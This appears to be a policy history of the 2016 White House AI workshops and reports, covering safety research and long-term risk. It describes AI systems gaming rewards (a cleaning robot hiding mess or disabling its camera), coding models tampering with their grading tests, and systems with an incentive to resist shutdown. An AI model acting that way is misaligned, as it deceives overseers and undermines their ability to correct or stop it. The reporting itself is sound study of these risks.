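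The organisers' example was a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The car has to recognise that it cannot cope and get a distracted person to take over. This is harder if the car is still learning, because it is no longer the same system that engineers tested, and harder again if the cars around it are learning too. The announcement did not mention general AI or superintelligence.

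Scherlis and his colleagues held two meetings. The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists a technical workshop on 27 June, which the university ran with its own partners, and the public workshop with OSTP on 28 June. The October report describes talks by Andrew Moore, the university's dean of computer science, and Dario Amodei of Google Brain as part of the White House workshop, but both men spoke at the technical workshop on 27 June.

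The fullest account of what the speakers said is a set of notes that one participant posted online. According to the notes, Felten came up with the idea for the safety meeting in 2015. If that is right, he thought of at least this part of the series before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win in January 2016. This is second-hand evidence from one person, but it is the only evidence so far that the idea for any of the White House workshops came before that announcement.

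### The cleaning robot

Amodei's talk summarised "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper he and five colleagues had published days before. Several other speakers also referred to it. The paper describes what could go wrong with a robot that cleans offices or houses and learns by reinforcement learning, as AlphaGo did, but gets a numerical reward for cleaning instead of for winning.

The designers reward the robot for cleaning, but breaking a vase does not reduce its reward, so the robot will knock a vase over if that lets it clean faster. The designers could add a penalty for this negative side effect, but they cannot list everything else in the building that the robot should leave alone.

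A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by cleaning, but it can also disable its camera, cover the mess with something it cannot see through, or hide from people who might point out another mess. The designers wanted a clean room but rewarded a measurement of one. A capable learner will find ways to score well on the measurement without cleaning the room, which is called reward hacking.

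**Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray mobile phone. The surest way to teach it the difference is to ask people whether they have lost anything, but people don't want to be asked hundreds of times a day, so the robot has to learn the right behaviour from occasional answers.

**Safe exploration** means letting a system learn by trial and error without taking harmful actions. A cleaning robot can experiment with mopping strokes, but it should not have to put a wet mop into an electrical socket to learn that doing so is dangerous.

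A robot that learned to clean factory floors may have habits that are dangerous in an office, a problem called distributional shift. The robot ought to notice that its surroundings have changed and act more cautiously.

All of these failures could arise in an ordinary product, and none requires a conscious or hostile machine. This made the paper useful to people with very different views. According to the participant's notes, Amodei said the public paid too much attention to general AI and superintelligence. He regarded the long-term worries as extreme versions of accident risk, thought it was too early to work on them directly, and advised anyone who cared about them to start with the safety of current systems.

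Reward hacking is still unsolved in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Amodei had since co-founded, both reported that language models trained to write software sometimes tampered with the tests that graded them instead of fixing the program.

### Testing and safety engineering

Moore proposed a more immediate remedy. Nobody could read a trained network and predict what it would do, so he argued that the best protection was extensive testing. Developers should list the many bad outcomes that might occur and build a specialised test for each. The National Science and Technology Council gave the example of a photo-captioning program that had labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people as gorillas. The program had passed its general tests because it was right about a high percentage of all photographs. A separate test of how it labelled human faces, with people checking the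 results, could have caught the error.

Moore's method covers only the failures somebody has thought to list. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who spoke before him, was concerned with the others, the "unknown unknowns". He suggested running several models side by side and investigating any problem that showed up in one of them. Moore acknowledged that an AI system can behave in too many ways for anyone to check them all. The alternative is to prove mathematically that a system cannot do certain things, and he noted that attempts at proof often uncover dangerous cases. But Sarah Loos of Google warned on the second day that such proofs can take enormous amounts of computing.

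Other speakers wanted AI developers to learn from the engineers who build aircraft, power plants and bridges. Those engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which is checking that the requirements are right and complete. They also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Mike Wagner of Carnegie Mellon illustrated this with the rule that a car shall stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk. An engineer can easily check that the brakes work when the computer orders a stop, but it is much harder to say what justifies the computer in concluding from camera data that a pedestrian is present. A system that has learned from photographs contains no written definition of a pedestrian that anyone could check.

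According to the October report, some people told officials that AI needed to mature as other kinds of engineering had. A field typically starts as a craft, in which talented amateurs rely on intuition, then becomes a trade with accepted rules of thumb, and eventually a profession with established theory. Machine learning in 2016 was still partly a craft, since its practitioners could often make a system work without being able to explain why.

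The speakers also wanted safe systems in order to avoid a public backlash against AI. Moore feared that a single accident would frighten the public into stopping research that could save many lives. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI with genetically modified crops, which European consumers had rejected despite what he saw as large benefits. Members of a panel about the government's role preferred guidance, cooperation with developers and standards for certification, and none was willing to call for regulation of AI designs.

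### Who spoke about superintelligence

At least four speakers in Pittsburgh discussed superintelligence or very advanced AI, all of them on the technical day. Horvitz raised it first, to some amusement in the audience. He said that scientists should answer the public's fears, that some experts shared them, and that some people had come because of the subject. He did not say whether he thought the fears were reasonable.

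Only Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute argued that the danger deserved work for its own sake. He said a slight mismatch between a system's values and human values could lead to a very bad outcome, because the numbers inside a trained system do not correspond neatly to the things people care about. He also warned that a system that explores its surroundings may discover facts about itself, which could lead to reward hacking or loss of control. The panel that followed asked him no questions.

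Amodei mentioned superintelligence but recommended starting with other problems. Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon also wanted to deal with existing problems before discussing Skynet, the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. On the public day, somebody asked John Launchbury, a director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, whether countries racing to build AI should go slowly and securely or fast and riskily. The audience laughed, and he answered that they should go fast and securely.

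The participant who took these notes cared about long-term risk and selected passages relevant to it, so the subject probably came up less often than the notes suggest. Even so, according to the notes, almost nobody at the meeting took it seriously.

### New York: social and economic impacts

The organisers of the last workshop, "AI Now", deliberately limited it to the near term and left out long-term risk. NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) describes the near term as decisions due in the next five to ten years. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google co-chaired the workshop, and its four themes were inequality, health, labour and ethics. According to the AI Now Institute, which grew out of the event, 100 experts met privately during the day before a free public session in the evening. Crawford described the themes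 as structural issues of the present, and asked who would benefit from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and who would bear the risks.

Latanya Sweeney of Harvard had found that Google showed ads offering to look up arrest records when someone searched for a name that sounded black, such as hers. She told GeekWire that she had asked the company to change this and that it had chosen not to. She wanted elected politicians to set the norms that AI must follow, and suggested independent product testing like that done by consumer magazines. Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University doubted that a robot could do the work of caring for old people, and recommended paying human carers better.

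Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also spoke there about the company's work on a million eye scans from a London hospital. DeepMind hoped to use the scans to teach a program to spot early signs of disease. At the same event, Felten said the White House was pursuing its AI initiative because new technologies could benefit citizens.

### The request for information

OSTP invited written comments in the week of the Pittsburgh workshop. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared in the government's official journal on 27 June, with replies of up to 2,000 words due by 22 July. It listed eleven topics. The first four repeated the subjects of the original workshops, including "the safety and control issues for AI". The others covered research gaps, training and university staffing, cooperation between disciplines, data sets, prizes to encourage useful inventions,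 and anything else that respondents thought OSTP should consider. OSTP did not ask about general AI or superintelligence, so respondents who wrote about them did so unprompted.

OSTP received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry, and Felten and Lyons (2016) announced their release on 6 September. OSTP published them unedited as *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The responses vary widely. One person wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A software engineer complained that the PDF format makes documents hard for machines to read. A truck driver asked the government not to research AI because it would automate the driver's job.

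### Groups concerned with long-term risk

Three organisations that worked on long-term risk submitted public comments, one of them twice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian charity that studied how to keep a superintelligent machine under control, reprinted passages from all three in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI included nothing from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank with similar interests, though that group may still have submitted a comment.

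Nate Soares of MIRI tried to correct the misunderstanding that researchers feared machines would become conscious and rebel. He wrote that they worried a system might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite what people intended. He recommended technical research and cooperation between developers to avoid a race, and advised against broad regulation. His colleague Andrew Critch wanted researchers to think like computer security staff, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Critch's argument is also an objection to relying on Moore's tests. Trial and error is a sensible way to build today's software, but a superintelligent machine might get around its constraints in ways its testers had not imagined.

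Nick Bostrom replied for the Future of Humanity Institute, his research centre at Oxford, and listed four research topics that were ready for funding. The first two, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also on Amodei's list. The third was interruptibility, which means making sure that a system has no incentive to resist being stopped. A system that expects reward for finishing a task would lose that reward if it were switched off, so it has a reason to resist unless its designers remove that reason. The fourth was value learning, which means inferring what people want from how they behave, even though they are not perfectly rational.

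Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said people find it hard to write their values down because they share so much unspoken knowledge that they leave out what seems obvious, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Aguirre expected companies to pay for research that made AI more valuable but to neglect its safety and wider effects, so he asked for public money to study them.

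### Companies, trade bodies and civil-liberties groups

Google and X, an experimental laboratory with the same parent company, endorsed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". X listed the paper's five problems and called them the right technical challenges for making "better and safer real-world products". Two of the five were also among Bostrom's four topics, although he proposed them as protection against long-term risk and X treated them as product engineering. An official could fund research on reward hacking without deciding which of them was right.

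OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, took a position closer to Bostrom's. Ian Goodfellow wrote that over the very long term AI systems would have to understand and share their users' values, and that public funding would let researchers start work on this early. Boeing's reply was gloomier than any of these. Manuel Beltran wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", and worried that the rich and powerful might one day copy their brains into software and multiply their influence.

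IBM wrote mainly about benefits. According to FedScoop's *Experts*, the company also said the public would trust AI only if developers followed good practice on privacy, accountability and social norms. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the government to reduce bias in algorithms and promote a more diverse workforce. Many other respondents also raised diversity. Human Rights Watch wrote about autonomous weapons. These groups were concerned with people whom AI was already harming or might soon harm.

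Several respondents rejected concerns about long-term risk. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become sentient, and that AI works only within limits that humans set. Soares was trying to correct this view, and his answer is better, because the cleaning robot that covers up a mess is not sentient and breaks none of its designers' rules. The Niskanen Center, a libertarian think tank, said that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and school debating clubs. Castro and New (2016), writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, criticised "unfounded alarmist narratives" and asked OSTP to help dispel them.

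The two professional societies for AI researchers were also sceptical of superintelligence. Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote that it was decades away and might never arrive. Stephen Smith, the traffic-light researcher, replied for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that successes on narrow problems, such as AlphaGo's, had given people the false impression that AI had general, human-level intelligence. But he also called urgently for a discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep control. He objected to the superintelligence story but accepted much of the safety research that its believers wanted.

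### How many replies raised long-term risk

The first seventeen submissions in the published file give one estimate of the share that raises long-term risk. Two of them, or 12 per cent, clearly do. One warns that self-aware robots would work only for their own survival, and the other expresses fear of superintelligence controlled by a few. Two more arguably raise long-term risk, including one that mentions the Terminator, and counting them brings the share to 24 per cent.

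Seventeen replies is a very small sample. Even if it were random, two out of seventeen would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1.5 to 36 per cent. It is not random, because these early replies are mostly short notes from members of the public. They also came from fewer than seventeen people, since one person sent three and another sent the same text twice.

MIRI's selection includes passages from fourteen later submissions, eight of which treat long-term risk or the alignment of general AI as a serious matter. One of the eight is from GoodAI, a company trying to build general AI, which wrote about alignment as a design aim and gave no warning. With the two clear cases from the first seventeen, that makes at least ten submissions, or 6 per cent of the 161. Another five submissions, including the one from the Center for Data Innovation, mention the subject only to play it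 down, so at least 9 per cent discussed it. MIRI chose passages about safety and did not claim to have found them all, so the true figures are probably higher.

These numbers suggest that between 10 and 20 per cent of the submissions, or roughly 16 to 32, raised long-term risk as a real concern. OSTP also released the replies in a machine-readable format, so a reader could replace this estimate with a full count.

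## The October 2016 report "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"

The October report came out less than twelve weeks after the deadline for public comments. Felten and Garris's subcommittee wrote it, with Terah Lyons as executive secretary and help from staff across the White House and the departments. Holdren and Megan Smith signed the covering letter. Most of the 39-page main text covers uses of AI that already existed or seemed close, such as medical prediction, traffic control, drones, sentencing software and weapons. General AI and superintelligence take up about one page near the beginning, and proposals for monitoring progress towards them take up less than two more pages.

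### The 23 recommendations

Officials directed most of the recommendations at federal agencies and the rest at companies, universities and professional societies.

| Subject | Recommendations | Main requests | Number bearing on long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit and the government's own use of AI | 1–4 | Open data for training AI, more AI skill in agencies | 0 |
| Regulation and transport | 5–9 | Technical experts in regulatory decisions, new rules for self-driving cars and drones, automated air traffic control | 0 |
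| Monitoring progress | 10–12 | Tracking of milestones in the US, abroad and in industry | 3 |
| Research, workforce and jobs | 13–15 | More basic research, a study of the AI workforce, a report on automation | 1 |
| Fairness, ethics and safety | 16–19 | Evidence that systems used on people are fair and work, ethics teaching, safety engineering | 1 |
| International relations and security | 20–23 | A strategy for talks with other countries, cooperation on cybersecurity, one policy on autonomous weapons | 0 |

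None of the 23 recommendations mentions general AI, superintelligence or loss of control. The five counted in the last column (22 per cent) would help a government foresee very capable AI or keep it under control. Recommendations 10 to 12 are about watching for milestones, 13 calls for more basic and long-term research, and 19 calls for the discipline of AI safety engineering that speakers in Pittsburgh had wanted. A generous count could also include the recommendations on cybersecurity, autonomous weapons policy, and the teaching of ethics and safety, for a total of eight, while a strict one would include only the three on monitoring.

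Only recommendation 15, for the report on automation and jobs, had a deadline.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* opposed broad regulation of AI, as did most of the people who sent comments. It recommended that agencies weigh the risks AI removes from a product against those it adds, check whether existing rules already cover the problem, and keep compliance costs down. Its main example was the self-driving car. American drivers kill about one person for every 100 million miles they travel, so a machine that matches them must cope with many rare events, such as having to cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash. The Department of Transportation planned to allow tests, collect data on failures and relax its rules as evidence of safety built up. People who worried about superintelligence doubted that society could survive its failures and learn from them, as this method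 requires.

### The forecast for general AI

The National Science and Technology Council wrote that "a broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI, and that decades of attempts to cross it by widening narrow systems had made little headway. It reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The Council's Committee on Technology, which reviewed the text, agreed. Holdren and Smith wrote in their letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years.

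"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" supported this with the history of over-optimism in AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would beat all humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Early hopes for automatic translation were also far too optimistic. The report warned against assuming that a machine that does one task well could soon do everything else.

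That warning was sound, but the history supports the forecast less than it seems to. The machine Simon predicted did arrive, thirty years later than he forecast. The officials also noted that expert opinion on the date of general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away. In 2016, 2030 was only 14 years off, so at least some experts disagreed with the consensus. Elsewhere the officials cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. If so, their own 20-year forecast deserved as much doubt as the optimists' forecasts, and "very unlikely" was too confident.

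### The Müller and Bostrom survey

The pages on monitoring cite a survey that is hard to reconcile with the report's own forecast. According to the report, half of the AI researchers who replied thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance of human-level general AI by 2040.

For the survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They wanted to avoid terms that people associated with one side of the debate, so they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They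 also assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Two conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
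| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The years are each group's median answers. Interpolating linearly between the 10 and 50 per cent dates gives a rough chance of general AI by 2036, the end of the officials' 20 years. It is about 41 per cent for all respondents and 28 per cent for the most-cited authors, and neither figure is "very unlikely". The survey does fit the looser statement that general AI was at least decades away, since 2040 was 24 years off. The officials and the respondents disagreed mainly about the chance that it would come within 20 years.

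There are good reasons to discount the survey. People who had attended conferences on general AI supplied 42 per cent of the replies, and they were unusually likely to believe in it. Two of the four groups came from events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether others had stayed away for the same reason, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied. They got three answers, which showed no sign of a bias towards early dates but were far too few to rule one out. The medians also leave out the seven people who said that the chance would never reach 50 per cent. But the replies of the most-cited authors alone also give an even chance by 2050.

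In autumn 2016 Oren Etzioni, the keynote speaker in Seattle, published a poll of AI researchers that looks closer to the officials' view. In it, 67.5 per cent put superintelligence more than 25 years away, about a quarter said it would never come, and fewer than one in ten expected it within 25 years. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected to how Etzioni used this result. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" himself and was still worried. He and Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had asked about superintelligence, which would come after human-level AI, and had not asked about danger. They thought the two surveys were consistent.

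The officials called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and said such surveys were most useful when repeated, because repetition reveals changes in opinion. That is reasonable, but they did not explain why the private-sector consensus deserved more trust. They also left out the respondents' average estimate of a 31 per cent chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad, which was the survey's most important result for anyone deciding how much attention to give long-term risk.

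### Whether the same policies suit both cases

The Committee on Technology's second argument does not depend on when general AI arrives. The committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not those concerns were right.

This works for any policy that is worth its cost in both cases. It fails when a policy is worth its cost in only one case, because the right decision then depends on how likely that case is. The table applies the test to five policies, using illustrative numbers for each policy's benefit minus its cost, in arbitrary points.

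| Policy | Value if the fears are wrong | Value if the fears are right | Worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better computer security | +6 | +10 | In both cases |
| Thorough testing of AI products | +5 | +8 | In both cases |
| Basic AI research | +8 | +3 | In both cases |
| Safety research for AI far beyond today's | −1 | +19 | Only if the fears are right |
| Plans for secret or sudden progress | −1 | +9 | Only if the fears are right |

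Security supports the Committee's argument most clearly. Better defences stop criminals now, and they would also make it harder for a thief to steal a dangerous AI system or for the system to break into other computers.

Testing is nearly as clear, because ordinary products and very capable systems can both do things nobody intended. The National Science and Technology Council's report gives an example from Moritz Hardt, a researcher at Google. A company trains a program to spot false names, and the program learns that a first name nobody else uses is probably invented. A small ethnic minority with its own first names will have more unique names because of its size, so the program wrongly rejects its members. The designers did not intend this, and the data were an accurate sample of the population. The report argues that fairness and safety are technically related problems, since in both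 cases engineers need evidence that a system will not fail in unforeseen ways. It also says that if practitioners lack justified confidence that a system is safe and controllable, it "cannot and should not be deployed". Applied consistently, that rule would also prevent the release of an uncontrollable superintelligence, although none of the report's 23 recommendations would have enforced it.

Basic research is a less certain case because it is worth less if the fears are right, since faster progress in AI could also bring the danger closer. If that effect were large enough to make the +3 negative, the government would need opposite policies on basic research, the largest item in its AI budget, depending on whether the fears are right.

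The argument fails for safety research that takes a long time. If learning to control a superintelligent machine takes 25 years and general AI arrives in 2040, the work would have had to start in 2015. If it takes only ten years, it can wait until 2030. Nobody in 2016 knew how long the safety research would take, so a forecast that general AI is decades away does not by itself justify waiting. Early work might be wasted, because nobody knew what an advanced system would look like, which is why the table lists a small loss for it if the fears are wrong.

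The decision then depends on the probability *p* that the fears are right. The expected value of this research is 19*p* − (1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 5 per cent. For the plans in the last row, the threshold is 10 per cent. On average, the most-cited authors in the survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent if human-level AI is ever built. On these numbers, an official who accepted that figure would fund the research but not the plans, while one who thought the chance was 1 per cent would fund neither.

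"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" noted that academics and commercial laboratories published most basic AI research, and that competition might make the laboratories more secretive. If that happened, a government would want legal power to find out what a laboratory has built, but otherwise that power would mostly burden companies. Recommendation 12 was that industry "should work with government" to keep it informed, which any company could ignore.

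Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, wanted much more. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016), he proposed a public right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to search for powerful AI systems worldwide, as it already did for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He admitted that openness about how AI works could help people with bad intentions, but pointed to Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software, as proof that respectable companies also need watching.

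Progress may also come too quickly for officials to respond. Dafoe and Russell gave the example of Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist in the world, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that expert consensus can be a poor guide to how much time is left. It does not show that AI will develop in the same way, and history has many more confident predictions that came to nothing.

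### The case for the officials' position

The Committee said the policies were "almost exactly" the same, not identical, and it recommended one of the policies that the table treats as a difference. It said the best way to prepare for long-term risks was to address current security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the problems they might bring. It also accepted that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence. The Committee's position is a good reply to the objection about long lead times, because it means the work should start immediately.

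The cost also supports the officials' view. Preliminary estimates put federal spending on unclassified AI research at $1.2 billion in 2016. A programme of $10 million a year on the safety of advanced AI would have been less than 1 per cent of that, so adding it would have left the budget almost exactly the same.

The groups most worried about superintelligence mostly asked OSTP for technical research, some of it on problems that companies making ordinary products also wanted to solve. They did not ask for drastically different policies either.

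But the call for research on longer-term capabilities did not make it into the recommendations. Recommendation 13 is for "basic and long-term AI research", which officials justified on economic grounds. They argued that companies do too little basic research because they pay its full cost but share the benefits with everyone. Studies they cited put total research spending at between a quarter and half of the level that would be best for growth. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economic adviser, said that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Research on controlling advanced AI could have qualified for money under this recommendation, but so could almost any other AI research. The officials set no amount and put no agency in charge.

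### Monitoring and milestones

Recommendations 10 to 12, on monitoring, were more specific. Under recommendation 10, the subcommittee would follow developments in AI, keep an updated list of milestones, report regularly to senior members of the administration and consider reporting to the public. Recommendation 11 was for the government to watch for the same milestones in other countries, and recommendation 12 was for companies to tell the government whether they expected to reach one soon.

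The report suggested forecasting AI progress with repeated surveys and with prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen. It also cited research that had predicted new technologies from trends in scientific papers and patents.

At the workshops, officials had asked researchers what would show that general AI might be approaching. The answers reflected three theories of how it would come about:

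- **Broader tasks.** Narrow systems gradually take on wider and less structured work until one system can do nearly everything. A milestone would be a robot as good as a person at all routine housework, because the job includes many small tasks that nobody has fully specified.
- **Unified methods.** In 2016 engineers used different techniques for different problems. On this theory, they would combine these techniques over time, and a milestone would be a single method that handled a range of applications that used to need several.
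- **Specific technical problems.** General AI depends on solving a few hard problems, and the researchers most often mentioned transfer learning, which means using what a system learned in one task to learn another faster. For example, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.

The theories imply different warning signs. If the first is right, officials should test what products can do. If the third is right, the warning sign may be a research paper on a method that no product yet uses, and the new abilities could follow quickly.

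Monitoring also strengthens the argument that the same policies suit both cases. That argument covered only the near to medium term, and the milestones would show officials when to stop relying on it. This works only if the warning leaves enough time to prepare. The report did not say how to measure a milestone or what the government should do when somebody reached one. It also mentioned the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which there might be very little time between the last milestone and a superintelligent machine.

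### Obama's interview with Wired

Obama made much the same case in the magazine Wired. He guest-edited its November 2016 issue and, according to MIT News, chose to discuss AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor, moderated. Wired published the conversation on 12 October, the day the October report came out, but Futurism's *Obama* places the meeting in August, in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. Obama therefore held these views at least several weeks before the report came out.

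Obama said that general AI was "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show that general intelligence was coming. MIRI quoted him as suggesting that general AI might take three decades or five, if it happened at all, and that "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and deal with it.

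This was more relaxed than the October report. The Committee on Technology wanted research on managing advanced AI to begin immediately, while Obama, at least in this passage, left the problem to people who would have more warning. If the warning came late, they would have to start the research when they already needed its results.

The interview also bears on Elon Musk's claim to have pressed Obama for AI regulation. Obama told Wired that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who were concerned about superintelligent machines, which is the first sign from Obama's side that he had heard Musk's concern directly. He did not say when they spoke or connect the conversation to OSTP's decision to hold the workshops.

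### Reactions

Researchers working on long-term risk were mostly pleased. MIRI called the result "very promising" and the policy recommendations on general AI reasonable. It was glad that the officials had discussed the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and cited one of its own papers, on the poor record of AI predictions. MIRI was a small charity, and many computer scientists considered its subject science fiction. It had reason to welcome any serious discussion of that subject by the White House, so its praise reflects its low expectations more than the strength of the policies.

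Etzioni welcomed the report for nearly the opposite reason. Replying to Dafoe and Russell on 2 November, he said the report had partly relieved his concern that the media were misrepresenting Bostrom's work. The press picked up the calming message. Mlot's (2016) PCMag article, *White House*, covered the call for long-term research under a headline telling readers not to worry about killer robots.

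Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was also relieved. In *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (2017), he wrote that the officials had "wisely" ignored the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake people. In fact they had discussed it but declined to base policy on it. His complaints were about nearer problems. The officials had recognised that machine-learning programs cannot explain their answers, but had not discussed what a doctor should do with an unexplained diagnosis. They had also not discussed the personal data that Facebook and Google collect, and had left jobs and autonomous weapons for others to settle. Bundy expected AI to destroy jobs faster than it created them, at least at first, and feared a period of mass unemployment.

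Bundy also thought it obvious that recent successes in games, including Go, had helped trigger the concern about AI, along with self-driving cars, voice assistants and fear of the Singularity. But he was writing from Edinburgh about the general mood and had no part in OSTP's decisions.

The most hostile response came from Hibbard, who thought the officials had badly underestimated AI. They had written that many people compared its promise to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected, without offering evidence, that the officials knew this and chose a weaker comparison to avoid alarming the public.

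Many AI researchers went further than the officials in dismissing superintelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* criticised researchers who now argued that it could never be achieved, and used the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study as an example. The officials cited that study several times but did not rule superintelligence out, and they expected narrow systems to keep overtaking people at one task after another.

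### The December report on automation and jobs

The White House met the deadline in recommendation 15 by publishing the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) on 20 December, a month before Obama left office. The report cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 per cent of American jobs over the next decade or two. The higher figure comes from a study that judged whole occupations, and the lower one from a study that judged the separate tasks within each job. Low-paid workers faced the most pressure. Using the study of whole occupations, the economists calculated that automation would put pressure on 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour but only 4 per cent of those paying more than $40. Self-driving vehicles alone might eliminate or greatly change 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs. The report recommended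 investing in AI, educating people for new kinds of work, and strengthening unemployment insurance and other support for those who lost their jobs. In an accompanying web post of the same title, White House staff admitted that the evidence did not allow specific predictions. A box in the report considered whether AI might one day replace most human work, so that society would need some way other than wages to share out what it produces, but the economists called this speculative. In the covering letter, Holdren and Smith called human-level machines within 20 years "unlikely". They had written "very unlikely" in their October letter ten weeks earlier, and they did not explain the change.

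## The National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan

The October report called for research on managing very capable AI but did not name any topics. Its companion, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, lists a few. The plan sets priorities for federally funded AI research. It comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, through which US federal agencies coordinate their work on computing.

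### How a task force wrote the plan

On 15 June 2016 Felten and Garris's subcommittee directed the NITRD subcommittee to produce a national plan. NITRD set up a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, which drafted the plan by September. The task force's co-chairs were Lynne Parker, who headed the National Science Foundation division that funds much academic AI research, and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies.

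The ten other members came from bodies such as NASA, the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. They included John Launchbury of DARPA, who had told the Pittsburgh audience that countries should build AI fast and securely, and Garris, who worked on both October documents. Garris listed sixteen agencies and offices that contributed to the plan or approved it, including the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency.

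The task force had instructions to concentrate on research that companies were unlikely to fund. Its members assumed that industry would spend more on AI every year but would neglect work whose benefits go to everyone. Research on controlling machines that do not exist yet is a good example, since no company can sell it. The task force drew on the public comments, discussions at AI meetings, published research and a budget office survey of agencies that fund information technology. Its job did not include setting policy on the use of AI, and it left the effect on employment to the White House economists.

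### Matheny and the Future of Humanity Institute

Matheny had worked on long-term risk before he joined the government. He was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford, from 2009 to 2010. The biography published with his conference talk *Jason Matheny: Government-Driven Science and Technology* (2016) says his work there focused on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its future. As IARPA's director, he visited the institute to discuss AI safety, biosecurity and policy on existential risk, and the institute reported that it had been advising IARPA on such risks for some time.

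There is no direct evidence that Matheny put anything about long-term risk into the plan, which lists its contributors but not who drafted which part. The Future of Humanity Institute did not claim any influence on the plan either, even in its *Annual Review 2016*, which describes the institute's dealings with governments at some length and mentions consultations with IARPA, DARPA and the Department of Defense.

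The institute also had a way to reach the task force without Matheny, through its reply to OSTP's request for information. The plan's passage on long-term safety includes value learning, one of the four topics in that reply, but omits interruptibility, another of the four. The institute and DeepMind had published a paper on interruptibility in 2016 that more than a hundred media articles mentioned. If Matheny had simply passed on the institute's agenda, the plan would probably have included interruptibility too. A co-chair who took long-term safety seriously may have made it easier to include, but that is only a guess.

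### Seven strategies and two recommendations

The task force divided six of its seven strategies into 28 lines of research. Only one of the 28 is about long-term safety.

| Strategy | What the research is for | Lines of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term investment | Better perception, theory, robots and hardware, and general AI | 9 |
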